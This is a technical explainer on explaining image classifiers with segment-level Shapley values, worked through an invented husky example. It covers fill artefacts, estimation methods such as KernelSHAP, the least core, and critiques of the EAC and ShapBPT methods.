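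This correction is useful when only a classifier's outputs are available, but I would be careful about using it for Shapley values. It is meant to recover the full picture's prediction even when the tumour is hidden, so it may undo some of the effect the explanation is supposed to measure. It also grows quickly with the number of classes. For ImageNet's thousand classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler form for such cases.

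### The outline can reveal the object

Unlike covering random squares, covering an object exactly with grey leaves its shape in the picture, so a pair of sunglasses becomes a grey patch shaped like sunglasses.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether ResNet-50 used such shapes. In pictures that the network classified correctly, they covered each object with a mask that followed its outline. They then swapped the mask's diagonally opposite quarters, which hid an equal area but broke up the shape. Of the masking methods they compared, layer-wise masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the rearranged one. When the intact mask was filled with black or grey, the network was better at naming the missing object, especially for classes with a distinctive shape such as sunglasses and obelisks. The colour probably helped too, since many sunglasses are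 black and many obelisks are grey.

The error can give a segment too little or too much credit. If a grey silhouette keeps the score for "sunglasses" high, the sunglasses get too little credit. When black covered a prairie grouse, the network often answered "black grouse", a different bird. The score for "prairie grouse" then fell partly because of the black silhouette, which would give the hidden bird too much credit. Training with grey patches made the network much more robust to grey areas, but it still relied on the outline for some classes.

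Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask alone can reveal. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures from black-and-white masks that showed only where an attribution method's highest-ranked pixels were. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full pictures. The masks therefore contain information about the class, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it. The masks came from pixel methods rather than segments, but the silhouette of a bicycle or a giraffe probably reveals at least as much.

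Their remedy is a fill that is hard to detect. Each hidden pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed colour and rose to 0.58 with the new fill, without any retraining. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this test alongside ordinary insertion and deletion for the same reason. For a large segment, though, averaging neighbours produces a smooth smear that may still show the outline.

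Generated content can also reveal the removed segment's outline. *Task-Decoupled Image Inpainting Framework for Class-specific Object Remover* (2024) describes a generator trained to complete partly hidden objects of one class. Given a mask shaped like an object of that class, it drew matching features even when the original image contained no such object. General-purpose generators have a milder form of this problem, and *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) trains one to give stable results when the mask changes.

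Widening the hidden area helps remove the object. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which uses generated content in LIME, the object remained visible with a high class score when the generator filled only the hidden superpixels. Extending each superpixel by 8 pixels removed the object, and the score dropped sharply. However, hiding one segment then also hides part of its neighbours. For a head 100 pixels square, an 8-pixel border adds 3,456 pixels, or about a third of its area.

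### Are large segments better or worse than scattered pixels?

Hiding large segments creates fewer artificial edges than hiding small ones. If we hide half of a 224-by-224-pixel image as a single block, the border between the hidden and visible parts is 224 pixels long, compared with about 2,900 pixels if we hide randomly chosen 16-by-16 squares covering the same area.

Balasubramanian and Feizi hid regions of ResNet-50's input in random order and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A larger area means the classifier stayed more accurate as regions were hidden. They set the three segmentation methods to produce about the same number of regions.

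| Replacement | 16 × 16 squares | SLIC | Quickshift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.395 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| Layer-wise masking | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.551 |

The shape of the regions hardly matters with layer-wise masking, but when regions are filled with black, squares do far worse than superpixels, presumably because their regular pattern looks like a maze or a crossword. The artefact from black squares was so strong that hiding the most important squares first did less damage (0.340) than hiding random squares. Quickshift superpixels gave the expected order, with 0.124 for hiding the most important regions first and 0.395 for hiding random regions.

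These regions are all small, so the table is better evidence about shape than about size. Jain and colleagues varied the width of their squares from 14 to 56 pixels and found the bias at every size, though it was weaker for very large squares. They also found substantial bias with SLIC superpixels, so making regions follow the colours in the picture isn't enough to prevent it.

The outline problem is worse for object masks. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) prevents leakage by choosing which patches to delete without regard to the image or its class. Object masks can't be chosen this way because their borders follow the object. Scattered pixels can also leak information if an attribution method chose them, as the experiment by Rong and colleagues shows.

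On balance, a few large segments are safer. They avoid the crossword effect, which can overwhelm an explanation, and someone can check the few outlines by hand. One way to check an outline is to paint the same grey husky-shaped patch onto a photograph of an empty field. If the husky score rises, the outline itself counts as evidence of a husky, so the grey fill will understate the dog's importance.

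### Comparing at least two fills

Since no replacement is right for every classifier, the sensible approach is to use at least two and report where they disagree:

1. **Choose replacements with different weaknesses.** Grey and layer-wise masking are a good pair for a convolutional network, and grey and dropped patches for a transformer. Without access to the inside of the network, use grey and generated content with a slightly widened mask. Black and dark grey are too similar to be a useful comparison.
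2. **Look at the altered pictures and the classifier's top answers.** If the top answer is "crossword puzzle", or the generator has drawn a new dog, the replacement is adding evidence of its own.
3. **Compute the attributions under both and compare the rankings.** If the method relies on random samples, first repeat it with the same fill to see how much the ranking changes by chance.
4. **Report both sets of numbers and name the fills.** Give a single ranking only for segments that keep their order under both.

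For the invented husky example, the report could read: "The snow contributed 0.35 when removed segments were filled with grey and 0.30 when they were filled with generated content. The head contributed 0.45 with grey but only 0.10 with generated content, so the ranking depends on the fill." Readers can rely more on the finding about the snow than on either number for the head.

Two fills can also give similar results because they share a fault. For instance, black and white patches leave the same outline, so similar results from both don't rule out that the classifier is using that outline.

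A second fill adds few classifier runs when there are few segments. With three segments, each fill requires eight pictures, but the one with everything visible is the same under every fill, so two fills take 15 runs in total. Generated content takes more runs because the generator can draw something different each time, so it is better to average the scores over several versions.

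## Computing Shapley values over a handful of segments

Once the segments and the fill are chosen, the value function gives a class score for every combination of visible segments. The Shapley value reduces these scores to one number per segment.

### The formula

The Shapley value of segment i, out of n segments, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every set T of segments that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of segments in T. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the segments in T come before i. The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution, the change in the class score when i is added to the visible segments in T. The sum is therefore i's average marginal contribution over all orders of revealing the segments.

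This example uses a new set of invented scores for the husky picture, with the segments head (H), body (B) and snow (S). The score is zero when the fill replaces all three segments.

| Visible | None | H | B | S | H, B | H, S | B, S | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class score** | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Three segments can appear in six orders:

| Order | Head adds | Body adds | Snow adds |
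|---|---|---|---|
| H, B, S | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| H, S, B | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| B, H, S | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| B, S, H | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| S, H, B | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| S, B, H | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.44** | **0.32** | **0.16** |

The head adds 0.60 when it comes first but only 0.16 when it comes straight after the body. The body adds 0.50 when it comes first and 0.06 straight after the head. Either one alone gives a fairly high husky score, so whichever comes second adds little.

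### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, list them as follows:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the score of the whole picture, less the score of the fill. Here, 0.44 + 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.92.
- **Symmetry:** two segments that always add the same amount get the same value.
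- **Null player:** a segment that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one score is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

Because Shapley values are additive, someone can answer "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" by computing the values for both classes with the same segments and fill, then subtracting the Shih-tzu values from the husky values. Additivity doesn't help with converting logits to probabilities, because that conversion isn't additive. The husky's logit can rise while its probability stays the same if the other classes' logits also rise. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sees drawbacks in explaining either the logit or the probability and proposes a third quantity.

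Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a slightly different set of conditions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their main condition is consistency: if the classifier changes so that a segment adds at least as much as before, whichever other segments are present, its attribution must not fall.

The uniqueness result holds only once the segments and the value function are fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Shapley methods also differ in how they estimate the values.

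### Hiding one segment at a time

A simpler approach is to hide each segment on its own and record the fall in the score.

| Segment | Shapley value | Fall when hidden alone |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.44 | 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32 |
| Body | 0.32 | 0.92 − 0.74 = 0.18 |
| Snow | 0.16 | 0.92 − 0.66 = 0.26 |
| **Total** | **0.92** | **0.76** |

Ranking segments by how far the class score falls when each is removed puts the snow above the body. The head and body are partly interchangeable, so when one is removed, the other makes up for much of the loss, but no other segment makes up for the snow. The three falls also don't add up to the class score, so they can't be treated as shares of it.

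The scores from covering one segment at a time still correctly measure the effect of hiding only that part of the picture, which is different from what Shapley values measure. They take just four runs of the classifier, and computing exact Shapley values already includes those runs.

### What the exact calculation costs

Each extra segment doubles the number of pictures the classifier must evaluate. Ten segments require 1,024 pictures, which take about ten seconds at 100 pictures a second. Twenty segments require 1,048,576, which take nearly three hours at the same rate. An image has far too many pixels to calculate Shapley values exactly for each one.

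The number of orders grows even faster, but ten segments have only 1,024 distinct pictures across their roughly 3.6 million orders, so a program doesn't have to rerun the classifier for each order. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing each score for reuse, because the same combinations recur across sampled orders. For up to about 12 segments (4,096 pictures), there is rarely a good reason to estimate the values rather than compute them exactly.

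### Sampling orders

With more segments, the usual shortcut is to try a random sample of orders and average each segment's marginal contributions. For 20 segments, 100 orders require at most 1,902 pictures. The estimate has a standard error of

s / √K

where K is the number of orders and s is the standard deviation of the segment's contributions from one order to the next. For the husky's head, s is 0.18, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.018. On a real picture s is unknown, but the sampled contributions provide an estimate of it.

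Ranking two segments takes more care. The head gains most in orders where the body gains least, so the difference between their gains varies more than either gain does alone, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The true average difference is 0.12, and it takes about 36 orders to bring the standard error down to half of that. With only ten orders, the body could easily rank above the head.

A worst-case guarantee is much more expensive. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) proves one for a method that shares credit among the channels at each position in an image, and the same argument works for n segments. The chance that any of the estimates is off by ε or more is at most

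2n × exp(−2Kε² / R²)

where R is the range of possible contributions. A segment can change a probability by anything from −1 to +1, so R is 2. For ten segments, being 95 percent sure that every estimate is within 0.05 takes about 4,800 orders, which pass through some 43,000 incomplete pictures. The exact answer needs 1,024.

Choosing the orders well reduces the error. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simple method that pairs each random order with its reverse, so a segment that comes early in one comes late in the other. For the husky's head, the estimate from one pair is always between 0.40 and 0.46, with a standard error of 0.03, while two unrelated orders give a standard error of 0.13. In *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) spread the sample more evenly over the possible orders and got smaller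 errors from the same number of evaluations.

### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, takes a different route. Like LIME, it fits a linear model, but it forces the model to match the scores of the empty and full pictures exactly, and gives every other picture with s visible segments the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments out of n. If the regression includes every combination, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

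For three segments, all six incomplete pictures have a weight of 1/3, and the solution is short enough to do by hand. Average each segment's score alone with the fall when it is hidden, then shift all three numbers equally until they add up to 0.92:

- Head: (0.60 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.46
- Body: (0.50 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.34
- Snow: (0.10 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.18

These add up to 0.98 instead of 0.92, so we subtract 0.02 from each to get 0.44, 0.32 and 0.16. An ordinary regression on all eight pictures, with equal weights and no forced matches, gives similar values of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.15, but they add up to 0.89.

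The weights matter more when there are more segments. With ten, KernelSHAP gives a picture that shows or hides a single segment 70 times the weight of one that shows five. LIME gives more weight to nearly intact pictures, while KernelSHAP gives more to both nearly intact and nearly empty ones. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, so its attributions generally fail to add up, violate consistency, or both.

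In practice KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of pictures. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, noted that the original gave no error estimate and no advice on how many pictures to use. They explained a prediction about a person's income 250 times and found that nearly all the error was random variation between runs rather than bias. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but its results varied more, so they recommend the original. They added ways to estimate the uncertainty of each value and to work out when the sample is large enough.

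#### Better estimates from the same number of pictures

Covert and Lee's most useful change was paired sampling. Whenever the program scores a picture, it also scores the complement, with the visible and hidden segments swapped. For years, no one could fully explain why this worked so well. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shapley values depend only on the difference between each picture's score and its complement's. In the husky example, the head alone scores 0.60, and the body and snow together also score 0.60. If both scores rose to 0.70, no Shapley value would change. Paired sampling lets the regression separate these differences from the parts of the scores that cancel out.

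Another improvement changes which pictures the program tries. With ten segments, the original KernelSHAP picks a picture with one visible segment about 20 percent of the time and one with five about 7 percent of the time. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) gives every number of visible segments from one to nine the same chance, which made the estimates more accurate. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) avoids drawing the same combination twice. This method is about as accurate as an existing package, but it can use standard survey statistics to estimate the error.

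*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) improves the linear model itself by adding terms for combinations of segments, such as "head and body both visible". It then gives each segment its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient for every combination it belongs to. OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, first fits decision trees to find the combinations that matter and keeps only those that can affect the Shapley values.

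One of the OddSHAP benchmarks is a vision transformer classifying ImageNet pictures divided into 16 square patches, few enough to compute the true values from all 65,536 combinations. Each method used 1,705. The errors below are square roots of the published mean squared errors:

| Method | Typical error per patch |
|---|---|
| Sampling orders | 0.011 |
| PolySHAP, combinations of up to three | 0.006 |
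| LeverageSHAP (every size equally likely) | 0.006 |
| OddSHAP | 0.004 |
| RegressionMSR (decision trees plus a correction) | 0.003 |

If the patches share a score of 0.90, the average share is 0.056. Estimates from sampling orders are off by about a fifth of that average, and those from the best methods by about 6 percent of it. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight benchmarks, most of which used tabular data rather than images. A method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more players did very well on several models built from decision trees, but its error on the vision transformer was 0.023, the second worst of 11 methods. Image classifiers apparently combine evidence from many places at once, so this assumption may fail on images even if it works on tabular data.

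### What a reader can take from the numbers

Because the values sum to the total, "the head accounts for 0.44 of the 0.92" is a complete statement, and a reader can check whether the list leaves anything out. A value's sign shows whether the segment raised or lowered the score on average. The list is short because it uses segments, not because of the Shapley formula.

The axioms don't guarantee that the segment with the largest Shapley value is the one whose removal would change the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier stops answering "husky" when the score drops below 0.70. Hiding the snow lowers the score to 0.66 and changes the answer, while hiding the body lowers it only to 0.74 and leaves the answer unchanged, even though the body's Shapley value is twice the snow's. Anyone who wants to know what would change the decision can look at the scores for the altered pictures instead.

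Each marginal contribution is the causal effect of revealing a segment to this classifier, with this fill. The average over all orders isn't the effect of any single change to the picture, and it doesn't predict how the classifier's output would change if the dog stood on sand. Causal variants of Shapley values exist, but Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) note in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that such extensions often need a causal graph or other assumptions that are rarely available for images.

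### Changing the division changes the credit

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.90 whenever it can see the husky's head or its collar, and zero otherwise. With two segments, the head and the collar each get a Shapley value of 0.45. If we split the head into left and right halves, either of which is enough by itself, the three segments get 0.30 each. The head's total rises to 0.60 and the collar's falls to 0.30, even though the classifier and the photograph haven't changed. This happens because Shapley values satisfy symmetry, which requires segments that contribute equally to get equal values, so each half of the head gets as much as the collar.

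Defenders of Shapley values can reply that merging segments also changes the question, and that the effect is often small. In the worked example, merging the head and body into one "dog" segment gives the dog 0.74 and the snow 0.18. Before merging, the head and body totaled 0.76 and the snow had 0.16. This check needs no new model runs after an exact calculation, because the scores for merged segments are already in the table. If merging two segments changes the others' values substantially, the explanation should give both versions.

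Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that two of the axioms are wrong for pixels. They say symmetry rarely applies, because pixels in different places rarely contribute equally in every context. They also say that the null-player axiom (which they call "dummy") gives zero to every pixel in a patch when each is redundant given its neighbours, even though the patch as a whole matters. This second argument fails because if no pixel ever changed the score, whatever else was visible, then revealing the patch pixel by pixel would never change it either, and the patch wouldn't matter. The actual problem is that each pixel's share is too small to read, which is a good reason to use segments, or the Owen value that Zhou and colleagues prefer, but not a reason to reject the axioms.

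### One number hides how segments work together

Splitting the scores into surpluses shows that the head and body overlap, which can't be seen from the head's value of 0.44. A single segment's surplus is its score alone. A combination's surplus is its score minus the surpluses of all the smaller combinations inside it.

| Combination | Surplus |
|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 |
| Body | 0.50 |
| Snow | 0.10 |
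| Head and body | 0.66 − 0.60 − 0.50 = −0.44 |
| Head and snow | 0.74 − 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Body and snow | 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.10 = 0 |
| All three | 0.12 |

Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the Shapley value divides each surplus equally among the segments that produce it. The head's Shapley value is therefore 0.60 − 0.44/2 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/3 = 0.44. Very different surpluses can also give 0.44, so a reader can't recover the interactions from the Shapley values.

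Listing every surplus would make the explanation too long, since ten segments already form 45 pairs. One sentence about the largest surplus is usually enough, such as "The head and body largely duplicate each other, so hiding either one has a limited effect."

#### Choosing a few regions to show

Overlap also causes trouble when an explanation shows only the top few segments, because the segments with the highest Shapley values may not score highest together. In the husky picture, the head and body have the highest values, but together they score 0.66, while the head and snow score 0.74.

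Czarnecki and colleagues illustrate the problem with five players. Three of them jointly produce two items, and the other two jointly produce one. The Shapley value is 0.67 for each of the three and 0.50 for each of the two, so picking the top three leaves out the second group. The proposed method picks the player with the highest value, lowers the other players' values according to how much surplus they share with that player, and repeats.

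The new method was tested on a photograph of a brown bear divided into 247 superpixels, with the goal of selecting ten. Selecting by Shapley value alone put seven of the ten on the bear's shoulders. The new method spread the selection out more. This lowered the sum of the selected regions' Shapley values by 27 percent and the surplus they shared by 67 percent. Estimating the shared surpluses was slow, taking about an hour per 1,000 sampled orders on a supercomputer, and the bear photograph used 50,000 orders.

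Shared surplus is negative when two regions duplicate each other, like the husky's head and body, but large and positive when they work only as a pair. A method that avoids shared surplus may therefore break up regions that work only together. Checking the class score with only the chosen regions revealed can help catch this. With a handful of segments, a program can skip the selection rule and look up the best-scoring pair or trio.

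### Distracting objects and the least core

Because a Shapley value averages over contexts, it can also be positive for a segment that raises the class score when little else is visible but lowers it in the complete picture. *Seeing Through Distractions* calls any segment that lowers the score when added to the rest of the picture a contextual distractor. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire to one set of patches reduced the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still had a Shapley value of 3.60 because it raised the logit in the many contexts where the stove itself was mostly hidden.

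The paper, from October 2026, proposes using the least core, a concept from 1979, alongside the Shapley value. Both divide the full score among the segments, but the least core is based on the worst case instead of the average. A combination's shortfall is the amount by which its own score exceeds the total credit its members receive. The least core consists of the divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible.

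In the husky example, the body alone scores 0.50 but has a Shapley value of 0.32, which is the largest shortfall, at 0.18. The least core reduces the largest shortfall to 0.16 by giving the body 0.34, the head between 0.44 and 0.48, and the snow the rest of the 0.92. These values are close to the Shapley values, as expected in a picture without a distractor. Because the least core gives a range of answers here, a program needs an extra rule to choose one.

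*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) shows how much that rule can matter, using an artificial example with four useful players, worth 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors that add 5 each. A group gets a bonus of 60 if it includes all the useful players and no distractors. The useful players alone score 100, but adding both distractors lowers the score to 50.

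| Player | Shapley | Least core, smallest numbers | Least core, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, worth 6 | 7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, worth 8 | 9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, worth 12 | 13 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, worth 14 | 15 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Each distractor | 3 | −10 | −10 |

The Shapley values credit both distractors, although removing the pair would double the score. The usual rule for the least core picks the division with the smallest sum of squares, which exposes the distractors but makes the useful players look identical. The nucleolus also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on, and keeps the useful players in the right order. It is slow to compute exactly, so Kera and colleagues developed an approximation. For 16 players, the approximation took about 5 seconds, while an exact solver took 36 minutes on the runs that finished.

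The evidence from photographs is encouraging but narrow. *Seeing Through Distractions* covers 354 distractors for ResNet-50 in pictures divided into 49 patches. Their Shapley credit averaged 2.34 logit units and their least-core credit 1.26, and the Shapley credit was higher in 82.5 percent of cases. For random regions, the least core gave slightly more credit than Shapley, so it doesn't lower every score. But the researchers kept only regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, which is where their theory predicts a gap. The least core also gave the stove's fire a positive credit of 0.85, so the sign of the credit doesn't reliably reveal a distractor.

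These experiments checked only a sample of combinations, and Kera and colleagues found that sampling makes the method worse at what it should do best, which is giving distractors negative credit. In 60 artificial games, the smallest-numbers rule gave negative credit to every distractor when it used all combinations, but to only 88 percent when it used a tenth of them. Shapley values computed from all combinations gave negative credit to 64 percent. With ten segments or fewer, a program can include every combination, which is another advantage of segments over patches or pixels.

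An exact calculation also makes it possible to detect distractors more simply than with the least core, by checking whether any combination scores higher than the whole picture. In the artificial game, hiding one distractor lowers the score from 50 to 45 because the other still blocks the bonus, so hiding them one at a time would miss both. The full table of scores reveals them because it shows that the useful players score 100 on their own.

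## Two complete methods: fixed object masks and regions split on demand

Explain Any Concept (EAC), which Sun and colleagues published in 2023, divides a picture into object masks once and gives each mask a Shapley value. ShapBPT, which Rashid and colleagues published in 2026, starts with the whole picture and keeps splitting the regions that matter most to the classifier. EAC's masks are easier to name than ShapBPT's regions, but EAC can't correct a poor division afterward.

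### From photograph to explanation with EAC

EAC first runs SAM on the photograph and treats each mask as a segment. If SAM returns 20 masks, a list of 20 ones and zeros can describe any altered picture, with a one for each visible mask and a zero for each hidden one.

EAC next trains a surrogate, a small model that imitates the classifier on this one photograph. It hides random selections of masks, records the classifier's probabilities for every class, and trains the surrogate to predict those probabilities from the lists:

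surrogate(b) = last layer(h(b))

Here b is the list of ones and zeros, and h is the part that EAC trains. The last layer is a copy of the classifier's, and its weights stay fixed. For ResNet-50, h turns the 20 numbers into 2,048 features, which the last layer turns into 1,000 logits.

EAC then estimates the Shapley values from the surrogate. For each mask, it draws random sets of other masks and averages how much the class score rises when it adds the mask to each set. Sun and colleagues use 50,000 samples.

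Finally, EAC shows the set of masks with the highest total Shapley value and hides the rest of the picture. Taken literally, this rule keeps every mask with a positive value. In the husky example, the head, body and snow all have positive values, so the explanation would be the whole photograph. A useful display needs a cut-off, such as the top one or two masks. It should also show each mask's Shapley value, because a cut-out of the husky's head looks the same whether the head contributed 0.44 or 0.90.

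### What the surrogate can represent

Sun and colleagues argue that LIME's linear model is too simple to imitate a classifier, and that reusing the last layer makes EAC's surrogate more accurate. But Zaval and Ozer (2024), in *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model*, point out that EAC trains only a single linear layer. Two linear layers in a row are still linear, so the surrogate's logit for each class is

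logit = c + w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₂₀b₂₀

In the surrogate, each mask adds a fixed amount to the logit, whatever else is visible. Masks can interact only in the last step, which converts logits to probabilities. The surrogate therefore can't reproduce the effect of a segment like the stove's fire, which raised the "stove" logit in some contexts and lowered it in others. If EAC explained logits instead of probabilities, each mask's Shapley value would be its weight, and sampling would be unnecessary.

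Sun and colleagues tested the surrogate by replacing it with simpler versions. These are the ImageNet results, with insertion and deletion scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Surrogate | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per picture (insertion test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the classifier's last layer | 81.78 | 12.47 | 245 |
| With a last layer trained from scratch | 50.40 | 32.87 | 288 |
| Ordinary linear model | 78.11 | 14.08 | 36 |

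The ordinary linear model scored 3.7 points lower on insertion but ran almost seven times faster. The gap was wider on COCO, another collection of photographs, where it scored 74.86 against 87.08. The version with a new last layer did worst, probably because it had to learn roughly two million extra weights for each photograph. It could represent everything the shared version can, so its low score suggests poor training. In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues report a deletion score of 23.80 for EAC on ImageNet, almost twice the 12.47 in this test, so scores are only safe to compare within each test.

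Zaval and Ozer added a second trainable layer, with a nonlinear function between the two. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, using tanh improved the insertion score from 84.04 to 85.60 and the deletion score from 23.56 to 22.10. The time per picture rose only from 250 to 255 seconds. With sigmoid, which is also nonlinear, both scores were worse than the original's. A more flexible surrogate can therefore help a little, but nonlinearity alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

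### Does EAC need a surrogate?

Sun and colleagues say a surrogate is necessary because the same sampling with the actual classifier took more than 24 hours for one picture. But we can count how many runs 20 masks should need.

If EAC draws 50,000 samples for each mask and scores two pictures per sample, it needs

20 × 50,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 runs

That would take 24 hours at about 23 pictures a second, which roughly fits the reported time. But 20 masks have only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Running the classifier once on every combination would give the exact Shapley values for about half the cost of the "approximation". (If the 50,000 samples cover all the masks together, there are at most 100,000 runs, and it's hard to see why they would take a day.)

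Far fewer runs would be enough. At 100 pictures a second, the 245 seconds that EAC spends on one picture is enough time for 24,500 runs of the actual classifier. Each random order of 20 masks requires runs on 19 incomplete pictures, so there is time for about 1,290 orders. If a mask's contributions vary as much as those of the husky's head, with a standard deviation of 0.18, the standard error of its estimated Shapley value would be 0.18/√1,290 = 0.005. At 23 pictures a second, it would be about 0.01. Both estimates would use the classifier itself, so they would avoid the error that an imitation introduces.

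Sun and colleagues also say that explanations computed with the actual classifier, using slightly fewer samples, scored much worse than those computed with any of the surrogates, but they don't give the scores. This result is strange and may point to a fault in the experiment, because all of a surrogate's information about the photograph comes from that classifier.

A surrogate is still useful when every run is slow or costs money. But EAC's surrogate needs the weights of the classifier's last layer, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only class scores.

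### What EAC's scores compare

Sun and colleagues compared EAC with other methods on ImageNet, using ResNet-50. All of the competing methods in this table used superpixels.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.4 | 23.8 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 25.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 25.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.8 | 36.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 64.5 | 26.6 |

DeepLIFT passes the change in the score, relative to a baseline picture, back through the network. Sun and colleagues call it the second-best method on insertion and say EAC leads it by 8.2 points. But LIME is second in their table, so EAC's lead over the runner-up is 6.8 points. On COCO, the lead falls from 5.2 to 4.4 points for the same reason. EAC's advantage on deletion is much smaller, at 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on COCO.

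EAC's 19-point lead over KernelSHAP on insertion doesn't establish how much object masks help, because the two methods also differ in their surrogate and in how they estimate Shapley values. The number and size of the segments also affect the score. If each step of the insertion test reveals one segment regardless of its area, a mask that covers a whole dog restores most of the evidence in one step, while a method that uses superpixels needs several.

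Results in Hasić's *Towards Explainable Image Classification* help separate these effects. Monte Carlo estimates of Shapley values, like those in EAC but on superpixels, scored 82.3 for insertion and 24.2 for deletion with quickshift, and 80.7 and 23.8 with SLIC. These scores are close to EAC's, even though Hasić used no object masks. KernelSHAP and Monte Carlo sampling estimate the same Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's score of 64.5 probably reflects too few samples or poor settings. The two papers may differ in their test pictures or fill, but crediting the whole 19-point gap to SAM would be a mistake. The estimates took only 25 to 36 seconds per picture, and Hasić doesn't mention a surrogate.

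Hasić's own method, Any Segment Explanations (ASE), uses object masks but no Shapley values or surrogate. It combines masks from SAM and its successor SAM 2, and adds a segment for the area that neither covers. For each segment, ASE adds two numbers:

- the rise in the class score when only this segment is visible, compared with a blank picture
- the fall in the class score when only this segment is hidden

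For the husky, this gives 0.92 for the head, 0.68 for the body and 0.36 for the snow. These values are twice the averages in the hand calculation for KernelSHAP, so with three segments the ranking always matches the Shapley ranking. With more segments, ASE does not use any combination between "almost nothing visible" and "almost everything visible", so the rankings can differ.

ASE scored 91.1 for insertion and 9.0 for deletion on ResNet-50, and took 1.6 seconds per picture, compared with 60 for EAC on Hasić's machine. On MobileNet-v2, a smaller network, EAC's deletion score was slightly better, at 6.0 against 6.6. A program can therefore get excellent insertion and deletion scores without estimating Shapley values. The tests also favour ASE, whether or not it divides the credit well, because the two numbers it uses to rank segments measure the first step of an insertion curve and the first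 step of a deletion curve.

EAC did lead LIME by wide margins on other networks. Hasić repeats Sun and colleagues' scores of 74.7 for EAC against 61.3 for LIME on MobileNet-v2, and 89.6 against 76.2 on a vision transformer. Object masks may well help, but several things differ at once in these comparisons.

### Building a tree of regions

EAC depends entirely on its initial segmentation. If SAM misses a small mark or merges the husky's collar with its body, more samples will only give a more precise value for the wrong segment. Rashid and colleagues make this objection to both EAC and LIME. ShapBPT instead prepares a large set of possible regions and uses the classifier's scores to choose among them.

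It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions, choosing the pair with the smallest value of

distance = colour range² × area × √perimeter

All three quantities describe the region that the merge would create. The colour term finds the difference between the highest and lowest values in each of the red, green and blue channels, then sums the squares. Multiplying by area stops one region from absorbing everything else early on, and the perimeter term discourages ragged shapes.

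Suppose two patches of snow would form a region with an area of 400 pixels, a perimeter of 100 and a range of 10 in each colour. Their distance is 300 × 400 × 10 = 1,200,000. A dark ear and a bit of snow would form a region with an area of 100 pixels, a perimeter of 64 and a range of 50 in each colour. Their distance is 7,500 × 100 × 8 = 6,000,000, so the two patches of snow merge first.

After 50,175 merges, a 224-by-224-pixel image is a single region. The record of the merges is a binary partition tree, in which every region larger than a pixel has exactly two children. Building the tree doesn't require running the classifier.

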